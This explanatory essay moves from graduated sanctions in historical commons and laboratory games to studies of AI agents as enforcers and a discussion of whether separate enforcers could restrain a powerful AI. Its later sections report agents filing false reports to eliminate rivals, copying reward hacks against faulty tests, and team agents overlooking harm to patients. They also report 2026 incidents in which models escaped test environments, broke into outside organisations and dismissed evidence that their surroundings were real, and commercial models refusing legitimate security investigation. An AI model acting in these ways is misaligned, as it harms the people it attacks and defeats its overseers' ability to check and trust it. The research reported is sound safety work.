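Graduated sanctions help the group avoid treating honest people as cheats. Suppose that 95 of a hundred users mean to obey but slip up in one season out of twenty, and the other five break the rule every season. If the guards catch every violation, they will catch about five careful users and five cheats in the first season, so they can't tell the two apart from a first offence. Only one careful user in 400 would slip up in both of the first two seasons. About 95 per cent of the people caught both times would therefore be cheats,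 and a heavy fine for a second offence would rarely fall on a careful user.

This argument depends on users differing in how likely they are to break the rule. If they didn't, their records would provide no information about them. As its title indicates, *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous* (Iwasa and Lee, 2013) attaches a similar condition to its model's result.

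Rising penalties solve only part of the second-order problem, because somebody still has to impose the heavy ones. A detective can collect a bottle of sake by himself, but ostracism needs the whole village. It does have the advantage that refusing to help someone saves effort, as in the model of shunning. The threat of ostracism may also make the small fine easier to collect, since an offender who refuses to pay risks a much worse penalty.

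### How often real commons used them

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies that had evaluated Ostrom's principles. They found the principles well supported and divided three of them in two. They split monitoring, for example, into watching the users and watching the condition of the resource. The review is good evidence that successful groups tend to have these features, but weaker evidence that small first penalties cause the success, because people who already get along can safely be lenient with one another.

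A study of historical rulebooks found far fewer graduated penalties than Ostrom's list would suggest. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, examined the regulations of 24 commons in three countries over several centuries:

| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons studied | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Regulations that included a sanction | 42% | 45% | 79% |
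| Sanctions that were graduated | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Sanctions that varied with the offender or the circumstances | 1% | 27% | 0% |

In the Netherlands and Spain, more than half of the regulations had no sanction. Spanish commons rarely raised penalties for repeat offenders, but they often varied the penalty for the same offence depending on who committed it or when. For instance, theft at night could carry a different fine from theft by day.

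The graduated penalties that did exist were much like those in Ostrom's cases. In 1621, the Dutch common of Exel decided to count everyone's sheep on one day in September. An owner with too many would pay 6 stuivers for each extra sheep the first time and double that the second time, but the common left the penalty for a third offence open. The annual count made monitoring easy, since nobody had to watch the flocks all year. In Coevorden, the common with the most graduated sanctions, a quarter of them dealt with unbranded horses, unburied animals and neglected fences or ditches, all of which could quickly harm other people's crops or livestock.

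Some rulebooks also punished people for failing to enforce the rules. In 1704, the common of Raalterwoold set a fine of 2 gold guilders for grazing sheep or cutting sods on protected marshland. A sworn official who failed to report an offender owed four times as much. Students in laboratories seldom use this kind of second-order punishment, and Mathew never found it directly imposed among the Turkana. Unlike Axelrod's metanorm, the Raalterwoold rule applied only to officials who had accepted the duty to report, not to other users who kept quiet.

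De Moor and colleagues suggest that users who made their own rules understood the reasons for them and needed fewer threats. English manor courts gave users less control, and most English regulations came with a sanction. But all 24 commons lasted a long time, so the study can't show whether commons with other kinds of penalties collapsed sooner.

Written regulations can also make a commons look stricter than it was. Castellón's regulations set high fines, and only the books of actual fines show that offenders paid pennies. Ostrom's principle is about the penalties that offenders are likely to receive, which depend on the judgment of whoever catches them. The study by De Moor and colleagues is therefore strong evidence against the idea that lasting commons need a written scale of rising penalties, but weaker evidence on whether their guards were gentle with first offenders.

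### Sanctions in laboratory commons

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested the effect of fines in an experiment where groups of eight invested tokens in a common-pool resource. The return per token fell as the group invested more. Groups whose members could neither talk nor fine one another earned 21 per cent of the maximum possible gain from the resource. Groups that could fine but not talk earned 37 per cent, but only 9 per cent after subtracting the fines and what members spent to impose them, so fining without discussion left them worse off.

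Results changed when players could talk. Groups that could talk repeatedly but had no fines earned 73 per cent. Groups that talked once and then chose to have fines earned 90 per cent after paying for them, because they had agreed on how much each player should take and hardly anyone broke the agreement. Unlike Fehr and Gächter's students, they knew what counted as an offence before anyone was punished. However, because these groups chose to adopt fines, they may have been more cooperative from the start.

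Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, compared graduated fines with fixed ones, which that experiment did not do. Some of their groups had strict sanctions, and others had sanctions that depended on how often a player had broken the rules before. Graduated sanctions were more effective in the long term. It makes sense that the advantage would take time to appear, because nobody has a record at first, so a graduated system starts out lenient. A group that will soon break up may do no better with graduated sanctions than with fixed ones.

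Van Klingeren and Buskens also tested whether sanctions work better when groups choose them than when experimenters impose them, and found only partial support. One might expect a stronger result from Ostrom's cases, where users had a say in the rules. But students who choose between two ready-made systems have much less control than farmers who have been adjusting their own rules for generations.

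### Forest patrols in Ethiopia

A forest is harder to monitor than a canal gate because someone has to walk through it looking for illegal grazing or felling, and most of the trees belong to no particular person. If people monitored only as a by-product of use, large forests would get little monitoring.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld studied 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. The groups belonged to a programme to protect a mountain forest and the livelihoods of the Bale Oromo, who herd livestock there. The researchers used an experiment to identify "conditional cooperators", people who contribute more when they expect others to contribute more, and a survey to collect information about monitoring. They then compared the results with the state of each group's forest.

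Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, and monitoring was one of the main ways these members enforced cooperation. Ostrom described such users as willing to keep the rules if others do, which gives them a reason to check whether others are complying. Unlike irrigators, who can watch each other while waiting for water, forest users had to make a separate effort to patrol. These groups seem to have solved the second-order problem partly by having enough members who were willing to make that effort.

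A comparison between groups can't prove this on its own, since living beside a well-kept forest might also make people more cooperative. A later paper, Rustagi's *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, tests a more specific prediction. If enforcement works by keeping cattle out, it should help the trees that cattle eat and make no difference to the others. The paper found a benefit in young broadleaf trees, largest in the species most vulnerable to browsing, and no effect in conifers, which cattle avoid. Good soil or rain would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

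The same paper concludes that success requires both formal rules and civic-minded people. When civic-minded users enforced the rules, free riding became less attractive and other users grew more optimistic about their neighbours' contributions.

### Small units inside large systems

The communities in Ostrom's long-lasting cases had stable populations, and people expected their children and grandchildren to use the same land. A reputation for honesty was therefore valuable, and people had plenty of time to benefit from their efforts to enforce the rules. Differences in wealth or ethnicity did not strongly divide them. However, Ostrom chose these cases because they had survived, and she noted in *Reformulating the Commons* (2000) that many other communities fail to prevent overuse. Stability may also be partly a result of success, since families are more likely to stay where irrigation still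 works.

Some of these systems were fairly large. The canals near Valencia irrigate 16,000 hectares, and Castellón had about a thousand households. But a farmer there mainly had to watch the person next in line, and only needed the court or the syndic if that failed. Group size may matter less than whether someone who would be harmed by a violation can see it.

Governments can easily undermine this kind of enforcement. Fishers in many coastal areas have their own rules about who may fish where and with what equipment, and they can often enforce these rules if the government accepts them. But if officials insist that only the government can make rules, a fisher who dislikes a local rule can ask the government to overturn it.

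## How AI agents behave as enforcers

AI agents can monitor and punish one another, much as farmers on a shared canal watch their neighbours for cheating that would dry out their own fields. Researchers have tested AI agents in many of the games that people played in earlier experiments. The agents might leave punishment to others, as theory predicts selfish players will. They might also punish too much, or punish agents that have done nothing wrong.

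The first experiments with AI enforcers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues reported that such agents learned to avoid a poisonous berry better when other agents punished those that ate it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped further because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules. In 2023, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that learned from public punishments what their group disapproved of. These agents had a built-in motivation to punish as the group did, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would otherwise have left punishment to others.

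Recent experiments use language models, the systems behind chatbots. The models can play a game after reading its rules, so researchers don't have to train them to punish.

### Joining without punishing

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted a 2006 experiment in which people chose between groups with and without punishment. Seven agents running on the same model played fifteen rounds. In each round, each agent joined either a group whose members could punish and reward one another or a group whose members could not. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result among its members.

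Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on one another. Each token spent either took 3 tokens from another member as a punishment or gave that member 1 as a reward. The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per 100 rewards | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
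|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 166 | near 0% by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 6 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 5 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 71 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 8 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 60 | 69% |

Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-4o agents nearly always joined the sanctioning group but relied almost entirely on rewards. The last three models in the table are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Two of them often free-rode. An o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

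The lack of punishment among the agents that joined is weak evidence of second-order free riding. None of them contributed 5 tokens or fewer, so they had few serious offenders to punish. Rewards also cost the giver a token, so an agent that gives them isn't saving tokens. GPT-4o's agents look most like second-order free riders, since they held back about a third of their tokens and never fined one another for it, but they also earned the most, at 48.1 tokens a round.

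The Llama agents punished more than the ratio suggests. At contributions of 18.7 tokens, each would have earned about 51.2 tokens a round without punishment, but they earned 46.8. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys four, so each agent must have spent about one token a round on punishment.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and o1-preview played only one run. The experiment shows how much models of one generation differed but is a poor guide to how current models would behave.

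### Penalties that nobody carries out

Agents may also avoid peer punishment when they write their own rules. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), six agents played a public goods game for forty rounds, with 10 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.5. An agent could spend up to 3 tokens a round to punish another, who lost three times as much. Every ten rounds the simulation removed the poorest agent, and each survivor could propose up to two rules, which the group adopted or rejected by majority vote without discussion.

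The researchers ran this public goods game ten times, along with ten runs each of a trading game and a game of gathering resources on a grid. No agent in any of the 30 runs proposed that agents should punish one another at their own expense. The evidence is weaker than 30 runs would suggest, because only the ten public goods runs offered an action designed for this kind of punishment.

The agents did not object to penalties in general. In 29 of the 30 runs, they adopted rules under which some authority would impose penalties, such as an automatic deduction from anyone who contributed too little. But the simulation included no such authority, so each agent read the rule and decided for itself whether to comply.

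Niranjani and colleagues also used a computer to search for rules that would make the groups do well. The search found an instruction to contribute all 10 tokens and another to spend one token punishing someone who had contributed less. On a scale where 1 is the wealth full cooperation would produce, groups scored 0.74 with these rules, 0.56 with rules they had written themselves and 0.48 with no rules.

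The threat of punishment may have had little to do with this. The study's appendix defines "conflict" in the public goods game as the share of tokens that agents spent on punishment, and it was zero in every run. The instruction to contribute everything may have been enough. Agents without any rules also never punished, even though their groups were doing badly and spending one token would have taken three from a free rider. This is the closest that any of these experiments comes to plain shirking. However, an agent that expects the simulation to remove the poorest player has an unusually good reason to save its tokens.

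The rules from the search also hurt agents when the game changed. With a multiplier of 0.75, every token in the pot lost a quarter of its value, but agents with these rules kept contributing and did worse than agents with their own rules or no rules. Agents that voted on rules could see the new multiplier and adapt to it.

### Punishment that lowers contributions

Some models punish far more than is useful. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve publicly downloadable models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The public goods game was close to Fehr and Gächter's, with four players, ten rounds, 20 points each and a return of 0.4 per point. A player could spend up to 10 points punishing each of the others, and each point spent took three from the player being punished.

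In the median model, agents bought punishment in 97 per cent of runs and spent 2.5 points each per round. The targets lost another 7.5 points, so punishment destroyed about 10 points per agent per round. Raising contributions from nothing to the maximum would have earned each agent only 12 points.

Contributions did not rise to make up for this. Bin Tareaf could compare final-round contributions with and without punishment in nine models. In four of them, contributions were lower with punishment, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest drops in contributions.

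One likely reason is that these agents cooperated well when they couldn't punish. People's contributions usually decline over ten rounds, but in seven of eleven models the agents contributed more at the end than at the start. In four models, final contributions were above 95 per cent of the endowment. Punishment therefore had little room to increase cooperation, as with Alsobay and colleagues' online players.

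Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. Without the option to punish, agents running on one model always gave exactly half in the first and last rounds, and agents running on the other gave everything. If they behaved the same way throughout, no agent ever contributed less than its neighbours, so there was nobody to punish. The lack of punishment doesn't show how these models would treat a free rider.

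Teo found in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) that contributions also stayed flat or rose in an older family of models, Qwen 2.5, regardless of model size. The agents didn't contribute less in the last round even when the instructions said which round was last, so they were not reasoning backwards from the end of the game as selfish players would.

An agent that gives little weight to the price of punishing is unlikely to leave punishment to others, but it may punish even when doing so makes the group worse off. *Outraged AI* (2025) tested how much price matters to language models by letting them pay to punish an unfair division of money between two other players. The study varied the price over ten levels in 60 trials. According to its subtitle, the models put emotion ahead of cost.

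Small models can change their behaviour for trivial reasons, so these results may not carry over to stronger models. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, swapping the order of two actions in the instructions lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that groups of agents need institutions that keep sanctions proportionate and reversible, rather than simply more punishment, because one punishment can set off a cascade of others.

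### False reports against rivals

Agents that don't punish one another directly can report offenders to an authority that does. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three such settings for fifteen rounds each. Agents advertised products on social media, competed to give the best chatbot answers, or fished in a shared lake. All had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. Any agent could report another to the platform, which in the simplest version removed the accused agent immediately.

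Half the agents were "good" and half were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad ones by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which had to do with advertising, fishing or reporting. Other bad agents had instructions to win at all costs, and some of those instructions also suggested using reports to get rid of competitors.

The fine-tuned bad agents began filing false reports without anyone suggesting it. In the advertising and chatbot settings, their reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports were. One bad agent reported a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". The platform ended up removing good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

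At the lake, however, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. An advertiser gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, but a fisher gains most from the removal of those who take too many fish, so even a badly behaved agent has a reason to report the real offenders. Heckathorn's hypocrites, who break a rule themselves while making others keep it, are useful to their groups for a similar reason. Agents instructed to win at all costs reported offenders and non-offenders alike, and their false reports left the lake with no fishers within three rounds.

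Some of the reports that Ye and Steinhardt counted as false may have been true. They used a language model to decide who had broken the rules, and it caught only 76 to 80 per cent of the violators that a more expensive model found. These misses could inflate the count of false reports, but they can't explain why the bad agents wrote about eliminating competitors.

### Reputation for accurate reporting

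The obvious remedy is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small language model as the checker, since a large one would be too expensive to run on every report. Checking helped in every setting, but an agent whose false report failed could file another in the next round. Removing every agent whose report the checker rejected stopped this, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake or had an accurate report wrongly rejected.

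They therefore gave each agent a reputation for accurate reporting:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

where v is the number of its reports that the checker confirmed and f the number that it rejected. A new agent starts at two thirds. When an agent reports someone, the platform adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and checks the target once that score reaches two thirds. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but one with a worse record needs somebody else to report the same target. After the check, the platform updates the reputation of everyone who had reported the target and resets the score.

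A careful liar can get around this formula. Two confirmed reports cancel out one false one, so an agent can lie a third of the time and keep its reputation at two thirds. Ye and Steinhardt closed this gap by making false reports count for more each time. The first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)).

The two formulas treat a new agent that starts with false reports as follows:

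| False reports | Reputation, simple formula | Reputation, escalating formula | Confirmed reports needed to recover, simple | Confirmed reports needed to recover, escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

An agent that files 300 reports can still be at two thirds with 100 false ones under the simple formula, but with only nine under the escalating formula. Like graduated sanctions in a village, the escalating formula penalizes one false report fairly lightly and repeated ones heavily. It fails if an agent can return under a new name.

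Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports by how well each removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random. The first three score columns show results for fine-tuned bad agents, and the last shows the worst result across all twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

| Response to a report | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of twelve |
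|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check first, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Simple reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reputation with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Escalating penalties came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations. Removing false reporters did better against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, reaching 6.83 among the chatbots, because such agents file so many false reports that they are soon removed. A platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agent it faces would do better with escalating penalties.

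### What a report costs the reporter

Ye and Steinhardt's experiment is a good test of whether agents misuse enforcement, but it can't show whether they would shirk it, because a selfish agent had no reason to leave reporting to others. An agent gave up nothing by filing a report. It could report as many others as it liked in the same turn as its advertisement or catch, and the accused couldn't see who had reported them. In the advertising and chatbot settings, a successful report even helped the reporter by removing a competitor. Every agent was also told that reporting violations was its responsibility.

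In early trials of the chatbot setting, good agents concentrated on writing their answers and overlooked obvious violations by their opponents, so Ye and Steinhardt had to add a reminder to consider whether the last opponent had broken any rules. They say reports were still sparse in the final version and think many violations may have gone unreported.

They suggest requiring each agent to review another randomly chosen agent every few rounds, or paying a small bonus for accurate reports. Compulsory review would resemble the practice in Japanese villages where all eligible men took turns as guards. The bonus would be a bounty, which pays little when violations are rare.

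### Checks that no agent was assigned

The good chatbot agents were busy with something else and had nothing to gain by staying silent. Agents working as a team can stay silent in the same way, on a much larger scale. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), either one agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts, one for each coder.

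The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient below 1,000 dollars. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which mattered more. All of them ran on Anthropic's Claude, and agents in the same team used the same version.

To save money, teams let more sepsis cases go undetected than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The test included 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of them. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest.

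Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists' term for when bystanders each expect someone else to help. They had another language model read the records of every run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams. Agents that noticed the harm sometimes explained it away, or left it to someone else because it was outside their part of the program.

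To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers used mediation analysis, which measures how far a difference shrinks once the suspected cause is held constant. They first compared the share of sepsis cases caught in each arrangement with the share caught by the ordinary team. They then compared runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested, noticed and tried to fix the problem:

| Compared with the ordinary team | Extra cases caught | Extra cases caught in runs with the same behaviour | Share explained by the behaviour |
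|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 32 points | 12 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole program and who could change any part of it. The safety document set out the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made each coder more cautious, though it did not make agents test more or notice more harm. Only the two together reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent.

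The problem resembles second-order free riding because one agent's check would be enough to protect the whole project, and each agent leaves it to the others. The motive is different, though. A selfish player in a volunteer's dilemma waits to avoid the burden of acting. These coders all had the same goals, with no money of their own to save and no rivals to beat. They stayed within their assigned parts because developers train agents to follow instructions closely, which is usually good.

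A fine for failing to check would therefore address a motive these agents don't have. They needed to know whose job it was. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Putting one coder in charge of safety usually worked better. Przepiorka and Diekmann's students were likewise much more dependable when one of them could punish at a lower cost than the others and so was the obvious person to do it.

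The mediation analysis can't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap. The researchers didn't randomly assign which runs included testing and fixing, so those runs may have differed in other ways. The results for the safety lead are stronger evidence because the researchers decided which teams had one.

A second programming task gave weaker support. Agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, and teams scored 3 to 17 points lower on safety than single agents. But differences in testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. In a third task, agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for unethical clients. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 produced less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but teams with an independent ethics lead produced more ethical ones than the single agent.

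### Cheating that spreads after a rejection

Even a checker who catches every violation may not prevent the next one. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could pass that test only by writing code to fool it, which its instructions forbade, but it could also report the fault. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them.

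Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, whose agents cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record then cheated too, even though nearly every cheat was labeled "rejected".

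Rejection is a very mild punishment because the cheat only fails, as honest code did too, so an agent that copied a rejected cheat had little to lose. The agent could also find working code in the record that passed the faulty test, which it might not have thought of alone. In the evolutionary models, defectors spread because they earn more than others, but here agents copied a method that had just earned their teammate nothing. If others can learn from each violation how to commit it, enforcers have more to do even when they miss nothing, and they may need to hide the details of what they catch.

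Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 18 of 84 when a teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat. In another, the number of agents who cheated fell from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second. But once the record showed that the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

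Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each saw the work of six neighbours. A single planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. After three rounds, 30 per cent of agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

A warning protects everyone who reads it, so it is a public good much like punishment. Vaid chose which honest agents in the networks would post warnings, so the experiment measures what warnings achieve, not how many agents would volunteer them. The closest evidence on volunteering is that Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. Reporting the fault didn't require accusing a teammate or giving up tokens, and no teammate could retaliate with a fine. Other agents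 are less dependable, and Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

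## Whether many separate enforcers could restrain a powerful AI agent

The agents that warned their teammates about cheating had nothing to fear from the cheats. A more capable agent might retaliate, for instance by breaking into the computers of whoever reported it. Even if it didn't, it could be hard to stop. Companies and governments would weigh both problems when deciding whether to act or leave enforcement to others.

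### When one enforcer acts

Suppose an enforcer has a chance p of stopping the agent and gains b if it succeeds. It may also get a private reward r, such as a payment or a better reputation. Acting takes c in money and effort, and there is a chance q that the agent retaliates and causes a loss of L. If nobody else is going to act, a selfish enforcer acts when

pb + r > c + qL.

The table applies this to two agents, with no private reward. In both cases, success is worth 10, acting lowers the enforcer's payoff by 2, and retaliation would lower it by 20.

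| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping it | 50% | 25% |
| Chance that it retaliates | 10% | 20% |
| Expected benefit | 5 | 2.5 |
| Direct cost plus expected retaliation | 4 | 6 |
| Balance | +1 | −3.5 |

An enforcer has more to gain than lose by acting against the weaker agent, but not against the stronger one. Either change alone would have made acting a net loss. Halving the chance of success lowers the expected gain to 2.5, against an expected loss of 4, and doubling the risk of retaliation raises the expected loss to 6, against an expected gain of 5.

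Even when an enforcer would gain more than it loses by acting, it would rather another did it. The formula for the volunteer's dilemma gives about an 8 per cent chance that ten identical enforcers all wait if acting loses an enforcer a tenth of what each gains, and a 46 per cent chance if it loses half. For the weaker agent in the table, the ratio of loss to gain is 4 to 5. If one attempt is as good as several, the chance that all ten wait is then 78 per cent. The stronger agent creates a missing hero dilemma, in which selfish enforcers never act.

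Real enforcers may do better than this. The formula assumes that they can't talk to one another and that they all stand to gain equally. Companies and governments can talk, and a dangerous agent is unlikely to harm them all equally.

### When some can punish harder than others

In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) let some players in a public goods game impose larger fines than others. These groups cooperated as well and as efficiently as groups in which every member could impose the same fine, equal to the average in the unequal groups. The strong players punished more than the weak ones and earned more, but contributed about as much. In an earlier draft, Nikiforakis and colleagues had reported that strong players contributed less, so the evidence that they didn't exploit their position is not very firm.

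Results from games between two players are less encouraging. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating whatever the other does. In many such games, people who punish finish with less than people who don't, and some researchers had suspected this was because the players were equally powerful. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016), in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, still had doubts about that explanation. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, conclude from evolutionary game theory that unequal power makes it harder to sustain cooperation based on returning favours.

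The 2010 experiment suggests that a group can do well when one member punishes harder than the rest, as a large government might. But the strong players in that experiment did much of the enforcing, whereas a powerful AI agent may be the one that needs restraining. In Nikiforakis's experiment, the chance to retaliate ruined cooperation among strangers even though they were equally strong. A target that can punish harder than its enforcers would probably deter more of them.

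### Who caught the models that broke into companies

Several break-ins in 2026 show who detects a misbehaving AI and who bears the burden. In July, OpenAI was testing two models with reduced safety restrictions. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find the test's answers there. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that Claude models had also broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told these models that they were doing hacking exercises in simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

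The table draws on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its later assessment, and reports on Hugging Face.

| Model | What it did | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI models | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, and OpenAI's security team on its own side |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target | Anthropic |
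| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used one victim's passwords | The software registry removed the package automatically, and Anthropic traced it |
| Claude research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Anthropic |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic, about seven months later |

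In July, Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that it then knew its models had entered, and neither had noticed anything. Most of the detection therefore fell to Anthropic, which had a record of everything its models did. It first reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic reported in September that, after this review missed a fourth case, it scanned roughly 481 million records. No outside enforcer could have run these searches. A developer that cared only about its own interests could also have kept quiet, since victims who don't know about an attack can't complain.

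According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts detected the break-in, and other AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. The company first tried to use commercial AI models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. This briefly hindered the response, and the company switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

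Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done but not who was behind it. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face published its account. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI said its own team had also spotted the unusual activity. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* leaves it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's investigation.

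Hugging Face closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and brought in outside specialists. It needed no metanorm or bounty, because it was protecting its own business. It did less to punish the offender. The company reported the break-in to the police, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent and chose not to sue. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he instead asked for a full record of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers working on defences. Others would benefit from both, so Delangue was asking OpenAI to provide a public good.

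In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit that OpenAI's models had not attacked, asked a Californian court to bar OpenAI from causing more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. The non-profit argued that it had diverted work and resources to the incident (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). An order against OpenAI would protect every company its agents might enter, so the non-profit is the volunteer in a volunteer's dilemma. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

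### Deterring an agent, disabling it or charging its owner

A non-profit sued OpenAI rather than its model because a court can't do much to a model. An enforcer can try to deter an agent with penalties, disable it, or make its owner pay, and each method depends on different conditions.

Deterrence works only on an agent that responds to penalties. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (August 2026), Cowen and Pearson ask whether money could restrain "untethered" agents, meaning those that nobody can trace to a legally accountable person or company. An agent might be untethered because someone released it on purpose, because its creator died, or because its official owner is a shell company with no assets. They conclude that fines could work if the agent has a lasting identity, values money, and keeps its money where a court can seize it.

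The first two conditions are less likely to hold for software than for people. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, and the same program can call several models with different memories. A fine may therefore fall on a legal identity that whatever makes the decisions can easily abandon. Cowen and Pearson expect most agents to want money, since even one with no interest in the outside world needs computing power to keep running. But an agent could rewrite its instructions to ignore fines, much as a person might resolve never to give in to threats.

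A penalty also deters an agent only if the agent believes it is real. While Claude Mythos 5 was attacking real systems, it kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later replayed parts of the episode with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, and the model mostly carried on unless the evidence was unmistakable. A fine would do little to deter an agent that explains away evidence like this. Claude Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

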